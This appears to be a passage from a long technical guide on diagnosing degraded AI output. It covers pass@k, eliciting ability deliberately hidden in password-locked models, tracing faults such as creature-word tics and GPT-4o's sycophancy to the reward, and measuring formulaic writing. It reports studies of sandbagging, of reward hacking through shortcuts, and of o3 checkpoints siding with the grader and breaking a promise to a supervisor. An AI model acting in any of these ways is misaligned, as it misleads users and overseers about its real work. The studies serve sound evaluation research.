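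In the same experiments, larger models improved their answers by revising them, while smaller models gained little or nothing. Picking the best of eight fresh answers was about as effective as revising using selected critiques, so a tester should compare a revision with fresh attempts that use a similar amount of computation. Without that comparison, the tester can't tell whether the criticism helped or whether extra attempts alone would have produced the same improvement.

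A tester should also ask for criticism of work known to be sound. Saunders and colleagues had their models critique even perfect answers, and they warn that a misleading critique of good work may look just like a good critique of poor work. If a model finds equally serious faults in both, its admission that an essay is shallow is very weak evidence that it is. The same caution applies to agents that admit omissions when asked.

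A model that reports no flaws may still be able to tell the better answer from the worse one without being able to say why. Saunders and colleagues' measure can exaggerate this, because a model may have learned that a certain writing style tends to go with flawed summaries, without noticing any particular flaw. Their models are also several generations old and were trained specifically for each task, so the sizes of the gaps are of historical interest. The method still works for any model that can compare two of its own answers.

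### Drawing many answers

A language model picks tokens partly at random, so a single poor answer may be bad luck. Pass@*k* is the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. Chen and colleagues gave the usual estimator in the Codex paper. For a tester who draws *n* answers to a problem and finds *c* of them correct, it is

pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from the *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of those choices that contain only wrong answers. The fraction is therefore the chance that a random set of *k* answers contains no correct one. The score for a whole benchmark is the average of the result over its problems.

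Suppose that 5 of 100 answers are correct. For *k* = 1, pass@*k* is 1 − 95/100, or 5%. For *k* = 10, most of the factors cancel:

pass@10 = 1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87 × 86) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.42

For *k* = 50, the estimated chance of at least one success is about 97%. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − *c*/*n*)^*k*, which uses the observed success rate *c*/*n*, gives 40% at *k* = 10. It is too low on average because the curve flattens as the success rate rises, so overestimating the rate raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it.

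A high pass@*k* shows that a correct answer is within the model's range, but it assumes that somebody can pick that answer out. Chen and colleagues describe it as the score of an oracle who already knows the tests. A version of Codex with further training on self-contained functions solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% within 100 attempts. When the researchers selected one of the 100 programs by highest average token probability, without running the tests, they solved 44.5%. A user who couldn't check the programs would therefore have got only a small part of the benefit. A high pass@*k* combined with a low pass@1 does not establish degradation by itself. The tester should also find a way to get the better answer regularly, such as a prompt that raises pass@1 or a selection method that the user could apply.

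Lucky guesses inflate pass@*k*. Random guessing on a question with four options has a 25% chance of being right on one attempt, but a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten. A weak checker also inflates the score, and more so as *k* grows. If it accepts 2% of wrong programs, a model that never writes a correct one still has an 87% chance of appearing to solve the problem at least once in 100 attempts. Before treating a rare success as evidence, a tester should read the working or run stricter tests, and compare the success rate with what guessing would produce.

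Even genuine rare successes are easy to misread. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, with 128 attempts at each. The model failed every attempt on 25 of them. When they repeated the test without changing the model, it solved 7 of those 25, each exactly once in 128 attempts. If they had introduced a new prompt for the second test, they might well have credited it with the seven new solutions.

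Requiring two successes instead of one does not reliably prevent false discoveries. It removed all seven on this pair of runs, but Xu and colleagues had eleven separate evaluations of the untrained model, and across the 110 ordered pairs of these evaluations, an average of 5.8% of the previously unsolved problems still reached two successes. A more reliable method was to pool all eleven evaluations, or 1,408 attempts per problem, and test whether the success rate on each problem had risen by more than chance would explain, with a correction for testing many problems at once. When they held out each untrained evaluation in turn and tested it this way, they found no false improvements.

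A model that fails a problem 128 times may still be able to solve it. The failures rule out success rates above about 2.3%, at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.023)^128 is about 0.05. A model that succeeded 2% of the time would almost certainly solve the problem within 1,000 attempts. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. At a low temperature, a hundred attempts may all be slight variations on the same mistake. For one medium-sized Codex model, the best temperature was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for 100 attempts.

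### Allowing more time and better tools

If a model does better work at a higher effort setting, the lower setting was limiting its performance, as happened with Claude Code in March 2026. Too little reasoning may not have been the problem if a higher setting makes no difference.

Huang and colleagues, for example, tested 11 models on the same emotional-support conversations with reasoning turned on and off. Advice restraint improved significantly in three models, by 1.51 points for Qwen3.5-27B, 1.15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.33 for Claude Opus 4.5, and did not fall significantly in any. For GPT-5.4, the change was −0.19, with an interval from −0.58 to 0.18. But the instruction not to advise raised GPT-5.4's score by 2.10 points, so someone who had only tested reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model could not do better.

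The researchers had earlier concluded that reasoning makes models worse at holding back, because three reasoning models scored about two points below ordinary chat models. But the two groups differed in more than whether they reasoned. When the researchers changed only the reasoning setting, the effect disappeared, and they withdrew the claim.

A limit on answer length can make a change of style look like a loss of ability. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on solutions by gpt-oss-120b, a larger model that writes longer answers. The trained model adopted the longer style, and the share of its answers that hit the token limit rose from 16.5% to 65.3%. An answer cut off before the result counts as wrong, so the training that had improved the model most appeared to have caused the greatest loss of ability.

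Evaluators can guard against this with little effort by recording how many answers hit the limit in each condition and, if the shares differ, raising the limit and running the test again. A higher limit may not be enough. On the AIME problems, between 36% and 46% of the trained model's answers still hit the 8,192-token limit.

Results are harder to interpret when tools are involved. If a model multiplies two long numbers wrongly but gets the right result with a calculator, the model and calculator together can do the job, but this hardly shows that the model was holding back. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise treat tools as able to add to a model's abilities. There is stronger evidence of unused ability if the model had the calculator all along and guessed instead. When looking for unused ability, a tester should therefore provide the same tools in both conditions. Testers should compare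 performance with and without tools only to find out which tools the user should provide.

### Comparing with the model before tuning

A tester who can still get the version from before a round of fine-tuning can run it on the same tasks. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) describes such a comparison for a model that had first learned from worked solutions to puzzles and then went through reinforcement learning. On a set of hard olympiad mathematics problems, the number of hypotheses it proposed per solution fell from 2.0 to 0.6, and the number of times it backtracked fell from 0.41 to 0.08. On the training puzzles, both behaviours declined by 95% to 98% within 20 training steps, while the model solved many more of the puzzles.

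According to the paper, the model seldom needed to recover from a wrong approach to the puzzles because it had become better at choosing the right one. Recovering less often in exchange for better first choices would help on the puzzles but hurt on unfamiliar problems where the first approach often fails. The counts alone don't establish that the model's answers to hard problems got worse.

When the researchers added a reward for novelty, the two habits stayed closer to their earlier levels. This shows that reinforcement learning need not suppress them, but it doesn't show that the model trained without this reward could still use them, because the reward helped preserve the habits during training rather than restoring them afterwards. The same caveat applies whenever an older version does better, since the newer one may have lost the skill.

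If the older version does no better, both versions may have the same tendency to perform below their ability. The prompt may also have failed to make the task clear to the older version. While preparing their experiments, Greenblatt and colleagues found that a small model which had only been through pretraining often made no meaningful attempt at the task until they fine-tuned it on examples. A version from before tuning therefore needs a prompt suited to it, usually with a few worked examples. Base models also need such prompts when pass@*k* is used to compare them with their RLVR-trained successors.

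Anyone comparing two versions of a model should also run one version twice, to see how much the results vary when the model hasn't changed. Xu and colleagues ran an unchanged model twice on 200 mathematics problems, taking one answer to each, with the model set always to choose the most probable token. Nine problems went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. They traced most of this to the way servers process requests in batches. In a separate check, 16 verdicts changed when they sent 64 requests at a time, and 4 changed when they sent one at a time. Comparing success rates over 128 attempts gave far more stable results, with one problem changing from solved to unsolved and none the other way.

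### Fine-tuning on a few good examples

When no prompt works, a tester can train the model briefly on examples of good work. Greenblatt and colleagues tested how well this reveals ability by using models whose ability they had deliberately hidden. They trained the models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. In the coding task, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write programs as badly as a 1-billion-parameter one when the password was missing. The researchers could use the password to see what each model was capable of, then measure how much of that ability a method recovered without it.

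On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because each answer contains so little information. A model that had learned to hide its ability in both mathematics and programming recovered both after training on only one of them, sometimes even when each subject had its own password.

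Training on demonstrations did not always restore the models' hidden ability. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the trained models outperformed Llama but often remained far below their hidden level, however many demonstrations were used. On a task that involved explaining bugs, even good demonstrations did not bring the models up to that level, probably because the models could not imitate them well. A tester who has only mediocre examples, or examples in a style foreign to the model, may therefore get poor results because of the examples and wrongly conclude that the model can do no better.

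In tests without demonstrations, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers. This recovered most of the ability in programming, where the model sometimes answered correctly even while imitating a weak model. It worked less well on mathematics, because the model imitating a weak one almost never solved a problem and so earned little reward. When the researchers made a model hide its ability behind random tokens, reinforcement learning recovered nothing, because none of the output earned a reward.

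Greenblatt and colleagues give several reasons why abilities that nobody hid on purpose may be harder to recover. Their models had just been trained specifically on the task, so the skill was probably easy to bring out. The models had also learned a simple rule for when to hide it, while ordinary underperformance may depend on the context in complicated ways. When the researchers trained very small models from scratch to hide an ability, unlocking it took two to four times as much data as when they taught the models to hide it later.

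*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning on correct demonstrations the most widely adopted way to reveal ability that a model conceals. It tests its methods on password-locked models and on models instructed to underperform, so its results do not settle how well fine-tuning works on a shallow habit that a model picked up by accident.

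Xu and colleagues' main experiment gives a less favourable picture of training without outside examples. In three set-ups, Qwen3-8B learned from its own solutions, through fine-tuning on those that reached the known answer, fine-tuning on those that agreed with the majority, or reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with the majority. In a fourth, it learned from a similar number of solutions by the larger gpt-oss-120b. The researchers focused on 22 AIME problems that Qwen3-8B had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts before this training. Learning from the larger model's solutions clearly improved its results on 8 to 11 of these problems in each run, while learning from its own solutions improved them on at most two.

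This is what one would expect if a model must sometimes succeed before it can learn from its own successes. It does not show that the 22 problems were beyond the model. Reinforcement learning also failed in a way unrelated to the problems' difficulty. In all three runs, the model ended up repeating itself without stopping, and in one of them the majority vote became more accurate just before the collapse. A tester who saw only the final score might have mistaken a breakdown in training for a capability limit.

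The improvement from training on the larger model's solutions is just as ambiguous. Overall accuracy rose from about 18% to between 31% and 34%, but the solutions may have taught Qwen3-8B methods that it did not have. Of the ten problems it had never solved, five improved in at least one run with the larger model's solutions, compared with two with self-training. That difference could easily be due to chance. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) formally defines the difference between fine-tuning that brings out an ability and fine-tuning that teaches one, but in practice a tester usually has to rely on indirect evidence.

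The number of training examples helps show whether a gain comes from ability the model already had. One program can't contain the knowledge needed to write thousands of others, so a large gain from a single demonstration almost certainly comes from existing ability. A gain that needs several hundred worked solutions is harder to attribute. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and Woodworth, 2026) restricts how many parameters training may change, which also leaves less room for new skills. But this doesn't rule out new learning, because Xu and colleagues trained only a small add-on to Qwen3-8B and still got gains that may have come from it.

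Looking at where the improvement appears is more informative. If training on a few well-argued history essays also improves the model's essays on biology, the examples can't have supplied the biology. But they may have taught a general method of arguing, and training a weaker model on the same essays helps to check for that. If the weaker model's arguments improve just as much, the examples probably taught the method, and the stronger model's improvement is poor evidence that it had been holding back.

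## Tracing a loss of quality to the reward

A clearer request or a few good examples may show that a model could have done better, but not why it didn't. Training on the proxy reward may have taught it the fault. It may also have learned the fault in pretraining, or from examples its developer had it imitate, and then changing the reward would not help much. Four kinds of evidence point to the reward:

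- Growth over training. The fault becomes more common across checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved at successive points in one training run.
- Higher scores for the fault. Among several answers to the same prompt, those with the fault get a higher reward on average.
- Removal. The fault disappears, or becomes rarer, when the developer repeats the training without the part of the reward that favours it.
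- A sibling without the fault. A model with the same pretraining, but without the suspect training, does not show it.

Removal is the most convincing of these if the developer changes nothing else, but it takes a second training run. The others are easier to misread. Models often become more capable and give longer answers during training, so anything correlated with length or capability will increase too. A reward may favour a fault that the model never produces, so training can't reinforce it. Sibling models usually differ in several ways.

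A small difference in score can be enough to make a fault common. Reinforcement learning often balances the reward against the KL divergence from the starting model, multiplied by a weight λ. The ideal compromise makes the probability of each answer *y* proportional to

π₀(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/λ)

where π₀(*y*) is its probability under the starting model and *r*(*y*) is its reward. If answers with the fault are like the others except that they score δ higher, training multiplies the odds of the fault by e^(δ/λ). With δ = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, both invented, a fault in 1% of answers rises to about 7%. If the next model starts from there and gets the same reward, the rate reaches about 36%. Real training only approximates this, but the calculation shows how a habit can go unnoticed in one model and be obvious in its successor.

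### Creature words in OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) is an unusually detailed investigation of a trivial fault. From GPT-5.1 onwards, OpenAI's models put more and more goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Staff first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, while looking into complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had come across a few of these references asked staff to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%.

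A word may become more frequent because it suits the subject, so a rise in frequency alone does not show a fault. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as an expression that recurs with little connection to what the passage needs, and recommends comparing the model's prose with other writing for similar purposes and readers. OpenAI later also classed "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

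The creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4, and this time staff found them concentrated in one of the personalities that ChatGPT users could choose. That personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so the average Nerdy response contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as the average response without it. This alone does not show that the reward was responsible, because Nerdy's system prompt asked for playful language and told the model to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Those instructions might produce goblins even if training had not encouraged them.

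The reward audit was more informative. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave the creature outputs higher scores in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI does not state the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21. With 21 datasets, a reward with no bias either way would score the creature outputs higher in 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. Codex picked this reward out from others, which makes a coincidence more likely. Among 20 unbiased rewards, the chance that at least one would show a result this strong is nearly one in four. But OpenAI already suspected its personality training, so chance is not a very plausible explanation.

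Comparing outputs from the same task rules out the possibility that some tasks lead to both more goblins and higher scores, but it doesn't show that the reward favoured the creatures themselves. An answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful throughout, and the reward may have favoured the playfulness. One could check by replacing the goblin with a plain word, leaving the rest of the answer unchanged, and scoring it again.

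OpenAI also had to explain why mentions of goblins appeared without the Nerdy prompt, since it had applied the reward only with that prompt. Staff tracked the mentions over training, both with and without the prompt, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion. The habit had apparently spread beyond the setting in which OpenAI rewarded it.

A habit can also spread through reused training data. Developers often fine-tune a new model on outputs from an older one, so the new model learns to imitate habits that the reward made common in the older model. It then produces them more often, and its outputs may go into the next round of fine-tuning. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing goblins and gremlins. OpenAI did not measure how much of the spread came from reused data and how much from reinforcement learning itself.

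OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures, and filtered training data containing creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it mentioned creatures even more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, told the model never to talk about goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

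The investigation found two of the four kinds of evidence: the fault grew over training, and the reward gave higher scores to outputs that contained it. Mentions of goblins in GPT-5.4 fell after March, but that followed the withdrawal of the Nerdy personality and its prompt, not retraining. OpenAI did not compare sibling models and has not reported results from a model trained without the reward. Because it filtered the data at the same time as it removed the reward, even if a later model stopped mentioning goblins, we could not tell which change had worked. OpenAI's conclusion is still probably right, because the rise in GPT-5.5 suggests that the Nerdy prompt was not the whole explanation, and the audit gives a specific reason to suspect the reward.

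### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI had less evidence about a more serious fault a year earlier, when an update to GPT-4o made the model sycophantic. The update reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

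In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the training. The update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new reward probably made the sycophancy worse, because people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer.

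Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The changes could still have encouraged flattery when combined, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a flattering answer used to score 0.10 less than a frank one, and each of three changes adds 0.04 to the score for flattery. With any two of the changes, the flattering answer still scores 0.02 less than the frank one, so training discourages it. Adding the third puts it 0.02 ahead, so training begins to encourage it, which testing the changes one at a time would not reveal.

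OpenAI also tested the combined model and still released it. The results of its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. That trial relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, so it was not independent of the new reward, which came from the same kind of ratings.

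The only warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, who had talked to the model at length. Some thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers rather than these impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

The rollback implicates the update but doesn't show that the reward was responsible, because restoring the old version removed the whole update at once. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no audit of scores, no checkpoints and no version trained without the new reward. MacStories' *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* referred readers to another possible cause, a change in the system prompt. The prompt patch of 27 April doesn't show which explanation is right, because an instruction can suppress a habit whatever its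 origin, as the goblin instruction did in Codex. The thumbs-up reward is a plausible cause, but these posts provide much less evidence for it than the later audit did for the Nerdy reward.

### Removing part of the reward

Researchers with smaller models can afford the removal test that is missing from both of OpenAI's cases. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a precise version. A judge with a preference, such as for one animal over another, scores a second model's outputs, and the preference can pass to that model through the scores. The researchers had two judges score every output, and split the reward into a part that the judges shared and a part on which they differed:

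*r* = *c* + α*s*

Here *c* is the average of the two scores and *s* is half their difference. With α = 1, the reward is the first judge's score. With α = 0, only the shared part, *c*, remains. Trained on this, the model still learned the required format but no longer picked up the judge's preference. This held in both settings tested. The removed part made up only a few per cent of the variation in the reward, so a developer can't assume that a small component is harmless. In one case, the effect appeared with the original wording of the judge's preference but not with either of two paraphrases, so a removal test on a single wording may not generalise.

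*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* concerns harmless preferences, whereas *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) measures a loss of quality. Its researchers trained Qwen3 models on programming problems in an environment that let them score well through a shortcut. They then repeated the training with a correction that weakened the learning signal from shortcut solutions, in an additive and a multiplicative version. These are the percentages after training:

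| Model | Correction | Shortcut rate | LeetCode problems | HumanEval problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 79.0 | 11.5 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Additive | 47.9 | 13.2 | 59.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | Multiplicative | 18.1 | 20.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 75.2 | 14.0 | 62.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | Additive | 44.0 | 16.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Multiplicative | 16.0 | 24.5 | 67.1 |

The more effective the correction was against shortcuts, the better the model became at real programming. This pattern is hard to explain except by the reward for shortcuts. But the model trained without a correction may never have acquired the skill, and only an elicitation test of that model would show whether its poor work is degraded output or a capability limit.

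*Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes the same problem in a commercial-scale system, an 80-billion-parameter coding model developed by Alibaba's Qwen team. The model was trained partly on real software problems whose accepted solutions were already public. The team removed the most obvious traces of these solutions from the training environment, but as the model became more capable, it learned to retrieve the solutions by other means. The team then blocked a broad class of requests that could reach the original project, and told the model whenever it attempted one. After reading a selection of runs, they reported that the block had effectively eliminated the behaviour.

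The report plots the model's score on SWE-bench Verified over training with and without the block. With the block, the score still rose, so the model could improve without the shortcut. The average run also grew from 50 turns to 130, but the report does not give the number of turns without the block, so it is unclear how far the block caused the longer runs. The score without the block is also hard to interpret, because a retrieved solution counts as a success. The comparison supports the reward as the cause, since the model used the shortcut more as training continued and stopped when it no longer earned reward. But the block also prevented the model from using the shortcut, so the result does not show whether the model was still inclined to use it.

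### Models with and without reinforcement learning

Outsiders can't usually repeat a company's training, but they can compare models it has released. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks in data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and reconstructing damaged files. Each task could be done honestly but also offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required step or using information that wasn't meant to be part of the task. Thaman used logs of the models' actions to count the shortcuts they took, and scored correctness separately.

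The most useful comparison is between two DeepSeek models that share their architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 was trained mainly on worked examples after pretraining, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning. V3 took a shortcut in 0.6% of cases (95% interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and R1-Zero in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four kinds of task. V3's rates for the individual kinds of task, from 0.4% to 0.8%, are puzzling, because a single shortcut among the 60 steps that Thaman seems to have scored for each kind would already be 1.7%, but the overall gap between the models is too large for this to matter much.

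Thaman calls the comparison observational. R1-Zero had more reinforcement learning than V3, but it also had no worked examples, and examples of honest work may have kept V3's rate low. A third related model, with both the examples and the same reinforcement learning as R1-Zero, would help separate the two effects.

Other companies' models show a similar pattern. GPT-4o took shortcuts in 0.9% of cases, while the rates for OpenAI's four reasoning models ranged from 6.8% to 11.8%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 0.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.6%. But these models differ in far more than the amount of reinforcement learning. Anthropic's two models fit the pattern less well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a rate of 3.9% and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 0.0%, although Thaman describes reinforcement learning as one component of the newer model's training too. What a developer rewards seems to matter,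 not only how much reinforcement learning it uses.

Greater ability could also explain the higher rates. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists studies with conflicting results on whether more capable models take more shortcuts. Ability can't be the whole explanation in Thaman's results, since Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate, 88.5%, and took no shortcuts on the standard tasks.

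Thaman also closed off many of the shortcuts by restricting access to files and checking the steps more strictly. The average shortcut rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%. This suggests that the models had not needed most of the shortcuts.

### Whether o3 came to favour its grader

If training on a reward teaches a model to take shortcuts, it may teach a narrow habit for each kind of task, or a general tendency to do whatever the grader seems to reward. The general tendency is hard to detect because a model that aims to please the grader behaves like one that aims to help the user, as long as the grader rewards what the user wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell these two models apart.

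The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In the documents for one copy, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and users preferred double ones. In the documents for the other, the preferences were reversed. The researchers left these preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave accordingly. They then measured how often each copy used single quotation marks and calculated

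gap = logit(*p*₁) − logit(*p*₂)

where *p*₁ is the rate when the grader prefers single marks, *p*₂ is the rate when the grader prefers double marks, and logit(*p*) = log [*p* / (1 − *p*)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve the abilities of its reasoning model o3, without safety training. For each checkpoint they trained 36 copies, covering three features of coding style and every pairing of four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model favoured the grader over users and the other authorities more strongly as training went on. The model's preferences among the other authorities changed comparatively little.

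Those flat gaps are a useful but inconclusive control. If every checkpoint leaned equally towards the grader but later ones absorbed the documents better, the grader's advantage would appear to grow while the gaps between authorities that the model treats alike stayed near zero. Højmark and colleagues examined this explanation and several others, including longer reasoning, and concluded that none accounted for the rise. The rise was clear on short Python tasks and on a test involving a promise, but mixed on two others, one of which used more realistic agent work.

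The promise test is more relevant to quality than the choice of quotation marks, which makes no difference to the user. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, but then needed the tool to finish the job. Some copies had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time in the first group and 24% in the second. The late checkpoint did so 87% and 9% of the time. On the scale used for coding style, the gap between the groups grew from about 0.7 to 4.2.

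Before the fine-tuning, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents mainly affected its behaviour when they said that the grader valued honesty. The checkpoint could keep a promise, but usually did so only when it had learned that the grader would reward this. That is close to the definition of degraded output. But the evidence comes from one training run and short tasks, and the checkpoints were unreleased, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that people used.

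The same method also gave a cleaner sibling comparison than the DeepSeek one. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks that let them earn the reward by cheating. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original, which differed only in lacking this additional training. The average shift towards the grader's preference on one feature of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The reward in these tasks was badly flawed, so a company's ordinary training may have a weaker effect.

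### Imitation, prompts and cost

A model can learn a shortcut without reinforcement learning. Rogero gives the example of an image model trained to detect pneumonia from labelled X-rays, which learned to recognise the hospital where the scan was taken. In language models, the likely cause is usually fine-tuning on examples that already contain the fault. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, which covered about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, reported that it was harder than expected to produce shortcuts in Qwen 3 models through reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on examples of shortcuts spread the behaviour readily in the GPT-OSS family, but much less in Qwen 3.

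A checkpoint saved between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning helps to separate the effect of the fine-tuning examples from that of the reward. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of how shortcuts emerge, made this comparison on the HumanEval problems and reports that Qwen3-8B's shortcut rate rose from 0.03 after fine-tuning to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. Testing only the finished model would not have ruled out the examples as the main cause. However, the rates rose after both stages across the study's three models, so the examples may have introduced a habit that the reward then made common.

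System prompts are easier to rule out because a tester can swap them. The tester runs the old and new models with each of the old and new prompts. If the new model shows the fault with both prompts, the prompt is not the main cause. If the fault appears only when the new model has the new prompt, training has made the model respond differently to that prompt, and changing either the model or the prompt would help. Nobody outside OpenAI could run this test on the GPT-4o update once the company had withdrawn it.

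If a fault persists when the prompt tells the model to avoid it, that is only weak evidence that training on the reward caused the fault. Rogero reproduces a 2025 test by METR in which a model took shortcuts in 80% of attempts at a task. The rate was still 70% when the prompt asked it not to "reward hack", and it rose to 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the designer had probably intended. The habit evidently survived changes in wording, but a habit learned by imitation could survive them just as well.

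Limits on time or memory can cause what looks like a reward problem, because they give a model a reason to take shortcuts however it was trained. Thaman's harder tasks had more data, stricter requirements and tighter budgets, and the typical honest solution took 23 tool calls instead of 12. The shortcut rate rose in all 13 models without any retraining, for example from 0.0% to 1.8% in Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 0.6% to 3.9% in DeepSeek-V3 and from 13.9% to 22.3% in R1-Zero. Because the tasks changed in several ways at once, the budgets may not have been the main reason for the rise.

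The developer may also have built a penalty for long runs into the reward. The Qwen team lowered the reward for runs that exceeded a maximum number of turns, so that the model would learn to finish. Raising the effort setting can remove a limit that the product imposes, but it may not undo a habit of stopping early that the model learned from such a penalty. If more time and a larger budget make no difference, the penalty is a more likely cause, and the developer can test this by training the model again without it.

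## Formulaic writing and loss of variety

A competent essay can still disappoint a reader who has seen fifty like it. Many complaints about AI prose concern this repetition, which no judge can detect from a single answer. A tester therefore has to compare many texts and know which of three kinds of sameness to look for.

### Three kinds of sameness

A model may give much the same answer every time it gets the same prompt. Testers usually measure this with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. A tester draws perhaps 50 answers and averages the similarity over all pairs. The sampling temperature and system prompt must stay the same throughout.

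Different models may also give similar answers to the same prompt. The same calculation can measure this if the two answers in each pair come from different models. This similarity matters to people who consult several models hoping for independent ideas.

Stock phrasing, meaning words and constructions that recur whatever the subject, barely affects embedding similarity. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to unrelated prompts and found a similarity of 0.111 for pairs from the same model and 0.109 for pairs from different models. If a model has a recognisable style, this measure hardly detects it across topics.

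Counting words works better, provided the prompts stay the same. Fogarty (2026), in *Is AI getting worse at writing?*, describes a count by the website Parse, which gave 1,500 prompts to four ChatGPT models and found that the newer ones used "I'd" far more often. Counts from real-world text are harder to interpret. According to Entrepreneur's *Here Are the Tell-Tale Signs a Startup Founder Used AI to Apply*, the share of applications to the startup investor Y Combinator that contained the word "wedge" rose from under 1% in spring 2025 to over 20% in summer 2026. The rise could reflect a change in the models, more founders using them, or a fashion among founders.

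A tester can also label the main idea of each answer and calculate an effective number of ideas. If idea *i* appears in a share *pᵢ* of the answers, this is

e^*H*, where *H* = −Σ *pᵢ* log *pᵢ*

Four equally common ideas give an effective number of 4. If one idea accounts for 97% of the answers and three others account for 1% each, the effective number is about 1.2. This measure reflects content more directly than embeddings do, but its value depends on how finely the labeller divides ideas.

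### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known measurements come from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They extracted 26,070 open-ended requests, which have no single right answer, from real conversations with GPT-4. They then had more than 70 models answer each of 100 such requests 50 times, and reported the results for 25 models in detail.

In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. Between pairs of different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced identical sentences when asked for a motto for a social media page about success and wealth. The researchers also pooled the 25 models' 1,250 answers to each request and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average. If each model's answers had been distinct from the other models' answers,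 all 50 would have come from one model.

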